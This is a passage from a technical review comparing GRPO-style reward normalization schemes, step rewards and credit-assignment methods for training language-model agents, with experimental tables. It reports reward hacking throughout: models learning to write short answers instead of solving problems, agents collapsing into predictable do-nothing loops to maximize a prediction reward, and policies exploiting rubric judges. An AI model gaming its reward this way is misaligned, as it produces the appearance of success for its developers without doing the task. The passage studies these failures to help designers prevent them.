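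| (0, 1) | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| (0, 2) | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

Liu and colleagues give 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because they use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. GRPO treats the two groups alike, while GDPO gives a larger advantage to the rollout that satisfies both components. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves more generally that summing the scores before normalizing them can give different combinations of scores the same advantage.

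In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, GDPO gives every rollout an advantage of 0, as GRPO does, although they say it would not. Three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one component and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Their totals are all 1, so GRPO's advantages are all 0. The two components are exact opposites, so their normalized scores cancel when GDPO adds them.

More distinct advantages aren't obviously better, either. If the weighted sum expresses what the designer wants, two rollouts with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage. GDPO breaks the tie by giving more credit for whatever is rarer in the group. Suppose one of four rollouts is right but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted. With equal weights, GRPO gives each of the first three +0.58, while GDPO gives the right answer +0.73 and the two well-formatted ones +0.42.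 If well-formatted outputs were rarer than right answers, GDPO would favor format instead.

### GDPO in tool use, mathematics and code

For tool use, Liu and colleagues followed ToolRL's setup, with a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. They trained two Qwen2.5 models five times with each method and averaged the results. Accuracy is the mean over three categories of the Berkeley leaderboard.

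| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO led in accuracy by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger. The 0% is more surprising, because leaving out the division does separate the totals (0, 1) from (0, 2). Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability.

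Effective weights suggest a more specific reason. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so format has little influence in groups where correctness varies widely, with or without the division. In groups where correctness hardly varies, the division matters because it enlarges small differences in format into full-sized advantages. The model probably learned the format in those groups. If so, the amplification that undermines a designer's priorities was also useful in training.

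In mathematics, one component rewarded correct answers and the other rewarded outputs of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, and the share of answers that exceeded the token limit. The last column shows GDPO's average accuracy across all five benchmarks minus GRPO's.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
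| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% | 0.3 |

GDPO beat GRPO on AIME for every model and produced fewer overlong answers. But averaged over the five benchmarks, its lead was large only for the smallest model, where GRPO's correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps. All six trained models did worse on AIME than before training, even though training rewarded correct answers. They had learned to write much shorter answers to problems that often need long solutions.

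For code, the 7B model's reward combined the share of tests passed with a bonus for short, fully correct programs. GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. This lead nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues added a third component for programs that run without errors. With three components, GDPO produced fewer overlong and faulty programs than GRPO, but it passed fewer tests on all four benchmarks than it had with two.

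### Why the easy goal wins

On the 1.5B model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. A designer might respond by lowering the length weight, which Liu and colleagues tried on the 7B model with the correctness weight fixed at 1. They also tried gating the length reward on correctness. Each cell shows AIME accuracy and the share of overlong answers.

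| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the length weight hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5% of answers ran over, compared with 85.6% before training. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that stopping early is much easier for a model to learn than solving competition problems.

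Reducing the weight on the length component weakens the push toward short answers, but the correctness component counters that push only in groups where longer answers are right more often. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the length component distinguishes between them, and it favors the shorter ones. Once all the answers are short, the length component stops varying and loses its influence. By then the model rarely samples a long solution, so GRPO has few opportunities to reinforce one.

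*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and experiments. It analyzes reward components that no single rollout can satisfy together and finds that their weights affect how soon the secondary component takes over, but not where training ends up. On some prompts, the secondary component takes over at any positive weight, so no positive weight is safe for a training set that includes those prompts.

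The gate removes the reward for short wrong answers. At a length weight of 1, it raised AIME accuracy with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. On a 30-problem test, the accuracy gain is between one and two more problems solved.

Lowering the length weight also had more effect once the gate was in place. With gated GRPO, the share of overlong responses rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. With gated GDPO, nearly all of the change came as the weight dropped from 1 to 0.75, so it still gave only coarse control on AIME.

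The gate and GDPO both helped, but how much depended on the weight. At a weight of 0.25, gating raised average accuracy on the five benchmarks by nearly 2 points with either GRPO or GDPO, while switching from GRPO to GDPO added about half a point. At a weight of 1, gating left GRPO's average at 68.3% but raised GDPO's from 68.8% to 70.4%.

### A bonus that canceled out

Sometimes a component varies within the group and still leaves the advantages unchanged, like the consistency bonus in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model answered each of four presentations of a yes-or-no problem four times. An answer earned

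$$r = c + \tfrac12\max\bigl(0,\; a - [q^2+(1-q)^2]\bigr)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right, $a$ is the share of answers to the other three presentations that match it, and $q$ is the share of "yes" among all sixteen answers. The expression in square brackets is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the model gives it three times out of four for every presentation. Then $q$ is 0.75 and chance agreement is 0.625. A "yes" matches 75% of the other answers, so it earns 1 plus a bonus of 0.0625. A "no" earns 0. The rewards for one presentation are 1.0625, 1.0625, 1.0625 and 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. Without the bonus, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages would be the same.

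The bonus canceled out because GRPO formed a separate group for each presentation. Within a group, every "yes" answer earned one reward and every "no" answer earned another. With only two reward values, the advantages depend on how many rollouts got each value and which value is higher, not on how far apart the two values are. The bonus was too small to make a wrong answer outscore a right one, so it had no effect at any step.

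Normalizing each component separately would not have fixed this. In the example, the normalized bonus equals normalized correctness. In a group where the wrong answer is the most common and earns the bonus, the two normalized values are exact opposites, so equal weights would cancel the correctness signal.

The researchers then put all sixteen answers into one group, removed the division by the standard deviation and let the agreement term go below zero. The term could now change the update, but it turned the update's direction by only about 3 degrees on average. When the answers disagreed, the majority was almost always right, so rewarding agreement pushed the update the same way as rewarding correctness. Agreement rose by 1.8 points with one random seed and 0.2 with the other, and both gains were within the variation between seeds.

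*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, a bonus for how much the answers differ is the same for both, so it also cancels when GRPO compares them.

### Can separate normalization amplify noise?

GDPO and MO-GRPO give a component the same influence whether its scores range from 0 to 1 or from 0.80 to 0.81. In this invented group, correctness and grounding have equal weights, and one grounding score is 0.01 higher than the others.

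| Correctness | Grounding | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| 0 | 0.81 | −0.56 | +1.15 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.59 | −1.15 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.59 | −1.15 |

A score difference that could easily be classifier noise gives a wrong answer the same advantage as the right one. GDPO's batch step would leave the two advantages equal, because it rescales both by the same amount.

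*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) argues that the small constant in the denominator stabilizes a component that barely varies. It does if the scores are all identical or their spread is close in size to the constant. But MO-GRPO's published code uses a constant of 0.0001, which would shrink the grounding term in this example by only about 2%.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) supports the concern about noise theoretically, by deriving a lower bound on the error in GRPO's update for a single prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so if the standard deviation falls to a tenth of its value, the bound rises a hundredfold, other things being equal. The result concerns the total reward, but GDPO divides each component by its own standard deviation, as GRPO does with the total.

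The closest experiment used a single, finely graded reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items and rewarded each recommendation by the share of people who had named it. Because the method divided by each group's standard deviation, if only one recommendation in a group matched anything, a match with one person out of 40 got the same advantage as a match with all 40. Training a Llama model this way diverged after about 850 steps. A smaller Qwen model with an added length control trained normally, and the division even helped it. Amplifying small rewards this way is therefore a risk, but it doesn't always harm training.

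Normalizing each component separately can also dilute the influence of correctness. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, each of $K$ uncorrelated components has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two components, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. Verma attributes the failure of a five-component GDPO run to this dilution. Three modified versions also failed, and none of the four runs beat a single reward gated on correctness. These runs are weak evidence against GDPO in general, because one crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory at around step 213. A designer can also counteract the dilution by giving correctness a larger weight.

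Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ichihara and colleagues tested a component whose narrow spread is mostly noise. In the simulated choice among 50 options, the noisiest reward had the widest spread, so equalizing the components reduced that reward's influence. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when some reward models are less reliable than others.

They also tested an alternative that avoids this amplification. They estimated the mean and standard deviation of each translation reward once, on older data, and kept them fixed during training. The model did not lose accuracy to gain readability, although normalizing within each group worked slightly better. With a fixed scale, a difference of 0.01 stays small even when every other output in the group gets the same score. However, the designer has to measure the scale before training, and one scale may not suit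 every kind of input. In the translation data, the spread of the scores differed between news, literature, speech and social media.

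## When do rewards for each step help, and when do they ruin an agent?

An agent that takes 50 steps gets one score for all of them, whether it succeeds or fails. Working out how much each decision contributed to that score is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, according to *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026). GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, so it doesn't solve this problem.

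A designer can reward each step by adding a new reward, such as one for progress toward the goal, or by dividing the outcome reward among the steps. Adding a new reward is riskier, because the agent may pursue it instead of the task.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving toward the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning rewards during the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

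Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to reward progress without this side effect. The designer gives each state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a rollout through states $s_0, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

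$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's expected total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Without discounting, a loop that returns to its starting state earns no net shaping reward.

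Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any step reward that does not have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. The guarantee has three conditions:

- The potential depends only on the environment's state, and not on what the policy predicts or writes about it.
- Every rollout ends with the same potential, normally zero.
- Training maximizes the total reward, with the same $\gamma$, so a step's later costs count against it.

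Suppose the potential is the share of the three Palme d'Or facts that the agent has found. The Wrong Mann rollout gains 2/3 along the way, and under the second condition it must lose that 2/3 when it answers. If it keeps the 2/3, the reward is ordinary partial credit, and the theorem does not apply. If it loses the 2/3 and there is no discounting, every rollout for the question gets the same extra total, which GRPO subtracts out. Potential-based shaping can therefore change learning only if the algorithm scores steps separately. The reward from step $t$ onward is then the outcome minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so the last step gets less credit for a right answer if the agent already had most of the facts.

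### Perfect predictions and no finished tasks

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested a step reward that looks like potential-based shaping but doesn't meet its conditions. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it away. They had up to 50 steps and received 10 for success, 0 for failure, and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions.

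At each step, the agent also predicted some features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction's accuracy $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1, and the step earned

$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Over a rollout, these rewards telescope to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. But $\Phi_t$ measures the policy's own predictions, so the first condition fails. The third fails too, because the training code scored each step on its own reward alone. A good prediction raises the reward for the step that made it and lowers the reward for the next step, but that reduction doesn't count against the step that made the prediction.

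| Qwen3 model | Early peak in success | First test with no successes | Final success | Final success without the prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None above the baseline | Step 30 | 0% | 17.9% |
| 4B | 34.4% | Step 85 | 0.7% | 42.9% |
| 8B | 40.6% | Step 65 | 0% | 45.0% |

All three agents reached a prediction accuracy of 1.000 but used all 50 steps and completed almost no tasks. A collapsed 1.7B agent visited 1.25 locations per episode and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21% for a healthy agent. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so it looked better on a measure that a developer might well monitor. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which agents minimize surprise: why wouldn't such an agent go into a dark room and stay there?

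Agents also collapsed in WebShop, a simulated online store. With the prediction reward, they succeeded 0.5% of the time on both a small and a large version of the store, compared with 60.0% and 28.5% without it.

### Why a smaller coefficient made no difference

The obvious response is to shrink $\lambda$. In an all-fail group, this does nothing. Let $C$ be the task reward that all the failed attempts share and $s_i$ the prediction term before weighting, so that $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$. The mean is $C + \lambda\bar s$, the standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_s$, and the advantage is

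$$A_i = \frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient cancels, by the same arithmetic that gave a tiny format weight full influence in a group of wrong answers. The cancellation is only approximate when the penalty for invalid actions also varies, and it fails if $\lambda$ is so small that the penalty accounts for most of the spread.

The implementation made the amplification worse by pooling the individual steps of all four rollouts, up to 200 values, before computing the mean and standard deviation. The largest possible advantage is about 14 in a pool of 200 but less than 2 in a group of four. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

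A sweep over $\lambda$ confirmed the algebra. At values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the amplified advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and success ended at 1%, 0% and 1%. The collapse also reinforces itself, because an agent that moves toward predictable behavior succeeds less often, which produces more all-fail groups, where the prediction reward has the most influence. In the two runs where Wang tracked the share of all-fail groups, that share reached 100% as success reached zero.

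No intervention restored an agent after it had collapsed. Lowering $\lambda$ gradually to zero failed because the decline began while $\lambda$ was still about 0.068, and the agent did not recover during some 30 further steps with almost no prediction reward. With a faster schedule that finished before the decline, the agent ended at 40.1%. Removing the standard deviation 70 steps after success first reached zero had no effect over the next 50 steps, because every rollout was failing and the task reward gave the agent nothing to learn from.

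### Removing the standard deviation

Training without the division from the start prevented the collapse. The table shows the 4B model's success on 140 ALFWorld tasks, with one figure for each training run.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% |
| Prediction reward | 0.7%, 0% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups left out | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately and capped | 27.9%, 32.1% |
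| Prediction reward, no division | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 57.9% |

The last two rows show that the prediction reward no longer did harm, but it didn't help either. Normalizing it separately, as GDPO does, avoided the collapse but left both agents below their baselines. This directly supports the worry that separate normalization keeps amplifying a component after its real differences have become small.

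Tests of other algorithms suggest that dividing by the group's own standard deviation causes the collapse. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state, keeps this division and collapsed. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by a group's standard deviation, did not collapse. Neither did REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Each result comes from a single run with the prediction reward.

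In *GDPO*'s tool-use experiment, by contrast, the model that Liu and colleagues trained without this division never learned the required format. Both results make sense because the division amplifies whichever reward still varies when the task reward doesn't. In the tool-use experiment, that reward was for format, which the designers wanted and a model can learn without giving up correct calls. In ALFWorld, it was for predictability, which an agent can maximize by doing nothing useful. Removing the division returned both rewards to their small nominal sizes.

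The format reward's small size can't be the whole explanation, because even a weak reward should have slowly made well-formatted outputs more common. These outputs were rare at the start, at 4.7% on the benchmark. If they were equally rare in training, only about 18% of groups of four contained at least one. In the other groups, the update could favor good calls in the wrong format without any opposing signal. A larger format weight might have helped, since weights keep their intended proportions without the division that rescales each group. A designer who removes that division therefore has to set the weights again.

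### Which step rewards are dangerous?

Wang proposes that a step reward is dangerous under GRPO to the extent that it keeps varying within groups while its variation dominates the advantage. The reward's size hardly matters. Its variation can dominate when every attempt in a group fails, but also in other cases. In the small WebShop store, partial scores for purchases prevented strict all-fail groups, yet the prediction reward dominated from the first step.

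Four other rewards tested the idea on the 4B model:

| Step reward | How it varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | Soon became constant | No collapse, 38.6% |
| Correct recall of earlier observations | Kept varying as recall rose from 0.65 to 0.95 | No collapse, 44.3% |
| Increases in prediction accuracy, with no charge for decreases | Kept varying, because accuracy fluctuated around 0.92 | No collapse, 32.1% |
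| Random numbers with the same variance as the prediction reward | Kept varying | No collapse, 23.4% in tests during training |

The third reward has the same flaw as the bicycle reward. An agent whose accuracy goes up and down is rewarded for every rise without being penalized for the falls. Wang had predicted that this reward would be safe because accuracy would settle at its maximum, and revised the criterion when accuracy didn't settle there. The random reward reduced success a lot but never to zero, apparently because the agent had no way to earn more of it.

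The criterion is better at ruling out a collapse than at predicting one. Recall met the criterion because it kept varying and the agent could influence it, yet that agent finished level with the baseline average of 44.1%. Wang doesn't settle what else a collapse requires, but suggests that some useless behavior may have to earn the highest score. Staying in one place earns the highest score for predictions, but not for recall.

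Wang also built a warning rule that combines falling randomness in the agent's outputs, near-perfect predictions and episodes that run to the limit. It detected all three collapses in a held-out set of runs 13 to 73 steps in advance, and raised one false alarm in eleven runs that did not collapse.

### Moving the signal out of the reward

Training can also use the same information without including it in the advantage. Wang kept the ordinary task reward and added an auxiliary loss, a second objective that trains the model by imitation to write the correct prediction. The success rate on the 140 tasks was 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% in three runs, compared with 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6% for the matching baselines.

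Results with placebo targets contradict the apparent explanation for this gain, that an agent benefits from learning how its environment behaves. When Wang shuffled the correct predictions so that they no longer matched the situation, two runs reached 81.4% and 67.9%. Predictions filled with words unrelated to the environment gave 87.1%, and random words without the prediction format gave 67.9%. An extra pass over the same rollouts with no prediction target gave 48.6%, so the added computation doesn't explain the gain either. Wang concludes that the auxiliary update acts as a regularizer, steadying training whatever the targets contain.

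The remedy is less dependable than it appears from these figures. With the 8B model, correct predictions led to 85.0% success in one run and a complete collapse in two others, while shuffled predictions reached 79.3%. In WebShop, the auxiliary loss ended 3 points above the baseline in one run and 14 below it in another. All experiments used Qwen3 models and about a quarter of the usual ALFWorld training budget, which also makes the success rates lower than in other papers. The collapses are far too large and consistent to be chance, but the ranking of the placebos could easily change with more runs.

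### Dividing the outcome among the steps

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, reward steps for their estimated share of the outcome instead of for a separate skill. They first let an imitation-trained agent attempt each task many times. They then train a second model, the progress estimator, to give each step a score $\hat c_t$ so that the scores in a rollout add up to its final reward $R$:

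$$\mathcal{L} = \Bigl(\sum_t \hat c_t - R\Bigr)^2$$

A single rollout isn't enough to determine how to split the total, since many sets of scores have the same sum. The estimator has to learn the split by comparing rollouts in which similar steps appear in different combinations. During reinforcement learning, each step receives a reward of $\alpha\hat c_t + \beta g_t$, where $g_t$ is 1 if the environment could execute the action and 0 otherwise.

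Step rewards help when the algorithm is PPO, because its usual way of computing advantages shrinks the influence of a final reward with every step back in time. If the factor is 0.95 per step, an action 30 steps before the end gets about a fifth as much credit as the last action.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama agent trained with both step rewards succeeded on 79.1% of 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Removing either step reward lowered this to 77.6%, and PPO with only the outcome reward reached 73.9%. The full method solved seven more tasks than PPO and two more than the version whose only step reward was for executable actions. Across three benchmarks, it beat the best earlier method by an average of 2.5 points.

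The progress scores are relatively safe, because an accurate estimator gives a failed rollout a total near zero. The executability reward has no such limit, since an agent can earn $\beta$ repeatedly by taking valid but pointless steps. Nothing in the ALFWorld results suggests this happened, perhaps because the weights were well chosen. PPO also lacks the division that amplified small rewards in the Dark Room experiments.

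### One lucky success

Another way to divide credit is to compare what happened after different actions from the same state. GiGPO does this whenever several rollouts in a group reach the same state. In *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GiGPO succeeded on 87.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% when trained with GRPO.

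The same paper identifies a weakness. Suppose eight rollouts reach one state. Seven of them take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and also succeeds. One success says little about B, but GiGPO favors it. Li and colleagues' method, ECPO, makes two corrections. It groups the rollouts by action and pulls each action's average result toward the average for the state:

$$\tilde\mu_u = \frac{n_u\bar G_u + \kappa\mu}{n_u+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 2$$

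Here $n_u$ is the number of times action $u$ occurred, $\bar G_u$ is its average result and $\mu$ is the average result for the state. ECPO then normalizes these values and multiplies them by a reliability weight. The weight is roughly the share of the variation in results that the choice of action explains, but it is smaller when few rollouts reached the state. The table applies the formulas to the example, with a result of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

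| Action | Successes | GiGPO's step credit | ECPO, before the reliability weight | ECPO, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 7 | −0.05 on average | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| B | 1 of 1 | +0.38 | +1.34 | +0.03 |

The first correction doesn't help in this case. It moves B's average from 1 to 0.92, but the normalization that follows scales the small remaining difference back to full size, much as GRPO did with the prediction reward. The reliability weight solves the problem by shrinking the step credit almost to zero, because the choice between A and B explains only about 2% of the variation in results. The outcome reward then determines the update.

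Li and colleagues found that states with such lopsided evidence grew from 9% to 28% of repeated states during training. As the policy improves, it takes the same action in most states and tries the others only occasionally. ECPO raised the small model's success rate from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop, averaged over three seeds. Each correction alone gave nearly 90% on ALFWorld, so the first one evidently helps in other situations, such as those with more than two actions to compare. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.1 and 2.3 points on the two benchmarks.

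Larger groups also reduce the problem but require more rollouts. On ALFWorld, GiGPO reached 71.9% with groups of four and 90.6% with groups of ten, while ECPO reached 76.6% and 94.5%.

### Changing a step to see what it was worth

A more direct test of a step is to remove it. *TrajEvolve* (2026) deletes one step from a successful ALFWorld rollout and replays the rest. If the task then fails, the step was necessary. In one rollout, deleting the visit to a countertop made it impossible to pick up a knife, clean it and put it away. The method also leaves out steps it has already found redundant. Otherwise, when two steps do the same job, each would look unnecessary because the other was still in the replay.

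Deletion can't show what a failed rollout should have done, and it is a crude test for a search agent, which would have chosen its later queries differently without the deleted result. CVT-RL, the method in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, deletes steps or substitutes others to estimate their contribution to verified success. A later version of the work, by Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, drops deletion and calls the method PCCC-RL:

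1. The program saves the state of the tools before each decision.
2. For a selected decision, it restores that state twice. One branch takes the agent's original action, and the other takes a different valid action.
3. The same frozen policy finishes both branches. Each earns 1 if the answer and the full set of supporting passages are right, and 0 otherwise.
4. The difference $D$ between the two scores is a sample of what the decision was worth.

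In the Wrong Mann rollout, one branch would search for "Mann birthplace" and the other for "Delbert Mann birthplace". The program has to choose the alternative without looking at the original action, because otherwise it could pair bad actions with weak alternatives, which would make those actions look good.

Replaying every decision would cost too much, so a predictor first assigns each one a provisional credit $d$. The program then replays the decision with a known probability $q$, and the credit becomes

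$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D-d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if not. Suppose the predicted credit is 0.2, the true difference is 1 and the chance of a replay is 25%. The estimate is 3.4 when there is a replay and 0.2 when there isn't, which averages to 1. The predictor's error disappears on average, but single estimates can be far off.

Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B eight times with each method and counted an answer only if its evidence was also complete.

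| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| Replay, without the correction for selective sampling | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| C3, an earlier method that also runs alternative branches | 55.8% | 35.9% |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7% | 36.8% |

The lead over the uncorrected replay method is about 4 points on both tests, but it built up over many updates. After a single update from the same starting point, it was 0.12 and 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from zero. C3 was slightly ahead on a third test. At the largest amount of computation that Meng and colleagues could compare on MuSiQue, both C3 and replaying decisions uniformly did better than PCCC-RL.

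When the researchers changed the meaning of a passage or deleted it, the PCCC-RL agent reacted correctly in 69.4% of cases, compared with 63.8% for the uncorrected agent. A citation score can't establish whether an agent responds to such changes in its evidence.

Replay needs an environment that a program can save and restore exactly, such as a fixed collection of documents. It doesn't work for a live website or a purchase. Replay also needs a reliable verifier. When 20% of the verifier's labels were corrupted, accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, about the same as GRPO's.

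Training can also focus on a few decisions. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, 2026) reports relative gains of 37% and 26% over imitation training on two search benchmarks while supervising only 16% of the steps.

### Do outcome rewards really reinforce bad steps?

Many papers justify step rewards by arguing that an outcome reward reinforces a bad step whenever the rollout succeeds anyway. They call this reward miscalibration. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, reply that the same step also occurs in failed rollouts, and more often. Suppose the policy takes a flawed step with probability $q$, and the step raises the chance of failure by $r$. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, they find that its expected contribution to the advantage is

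$$E[A] = -\,q\,r\,(1-q)$$

which is negative unless the step is harmless or the policy always takes it.

The algebra is right. Suppose an agent repeats a search in 30% of rollouts, and succeeds in 50% of those and 60% of the rest. Overall success is 57%, so a success has an advantage of +0.43 and a failure one of −0.57. The average advantage of rollouts with a repeated search is therefore −0.07. Multiplying that by 0.3, their share of all rollouts, gives −0.021, which matches the formula. The formula is Wen and colleagues' theorem about sound and unsound reasoning, in different notation.

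Liu and colleagues' result requires that the flawed step lower the chance of success. Like Wen and colleagues' theorem, it therefore gives no protection against needless searches that do no harm, or against shortcuts that succeed more often than the proper method. Liu and colleagues describe the assumption inaccurately, saying that the flawed step is equally common in successful and failed rollouts. If that were so, the step would make no difference to success, and $r$ would be zero.

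Outcome rewards give a noisy signal even about harmful steps. In the example, half of the rollouts with a repeated search succeed, and each success reinforces the repetition. It takes about 50 rollouts with a repeated search before the average of −0.07 is as large as its typical random error. Outcome rewards therefore reinforce bad steps in individual rollouts, as their critics claim, but discourage them on average, as Liu and colleagues claim. Meng and colleagues' mathematics supports this view, because their replay-based credit gives the same update as the outcome reward in expectation. Any benefit therefore has to come from a less noisy estimate.

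*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) offers some evidence that the average effect is real. It estimated the value of individual tokens by sampling continuations with and without them. Although the reward depended only on outcomes, repeated GRPO updates on one batch steadily widened the gap in value between the tokens that training made more likely and those it made less likely.

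Yet Liu and colleagues found that agents became more confident in some repeated actions during training, even though repetition was more common in failed rollouts. They attribute this to gradient coupling. Successive prompts in an agent's rollout are nearly identical, so an update that reinforces a good action for one prompt can also reinforce a bad action for another. In ALFWorld, updating on a single example measurably changed the probabilities of actions in similar examples.

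Liu and colleagues model the coupling as a constant push $c$ toward the flawed action, opposed by a correction $qr(1-q)$, where $q$ is the action's probability. The correction is strongest at $q = 0.5$ and weakens as the action becomes more common, so they call everything above 0.5 a danger zone. But in their model, the threshold above which the action keeps growing more likely is higher than 0.5 and depends on $c$. With $r = 0.2$ and $c = 0.03$, the threshold is about 0.82, and below it the probability moves toward 0.18. This is a reason to start with imitation training, which can make flawed actions rare before reinforcement learning begins.

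To fix this, they train the agent on its main task and on judging whether actions are good or bad, and they add its common mistakes to the prompt. The table shows average success over three levels of difficulty.

| Model and test | GRPO | GRPO with the remedy | GiGPO | GiGPO with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 80.8% | 86.5% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| 1.5B, ScienceWorld | 49.0% | 54.5% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
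| 7B, ALFWorld | 89.7% | 92.0% | 92.4% | 94.3% |
| 7B, ScienceWorld | 57.7% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

These gains don't show that coupling, rather than noisy credit, was the main problem. The remedy uses labels for single steps, some from a larger model, so it also gives the agent new information about which steps were bad. Wang's placebo results are another reason for caution, since even an auxiliary task with meaningless content can improve an agent. Meanwhile, GiGPO's step-level credit improved on plain GRPO in every row.

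## How do policies exploit judges and rubrics made of many criteria?

A program can check whether an agent repaired software or found the right birthplace. Programs can seldom check medical advice or research summaries, so developers have a judge score them against a rubric. A policy can raise its rubric reward in two ways without writing better answers. The judge can mistakenly give its answers credit for criteria they don't meet. The answers can also meet the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention, which can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes. Most experiments on these failures used models that write a single answer without tools, so they are indirect evidence about agents.

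### From criteria to a reward

Each prompt usually has its own rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward for an answer as

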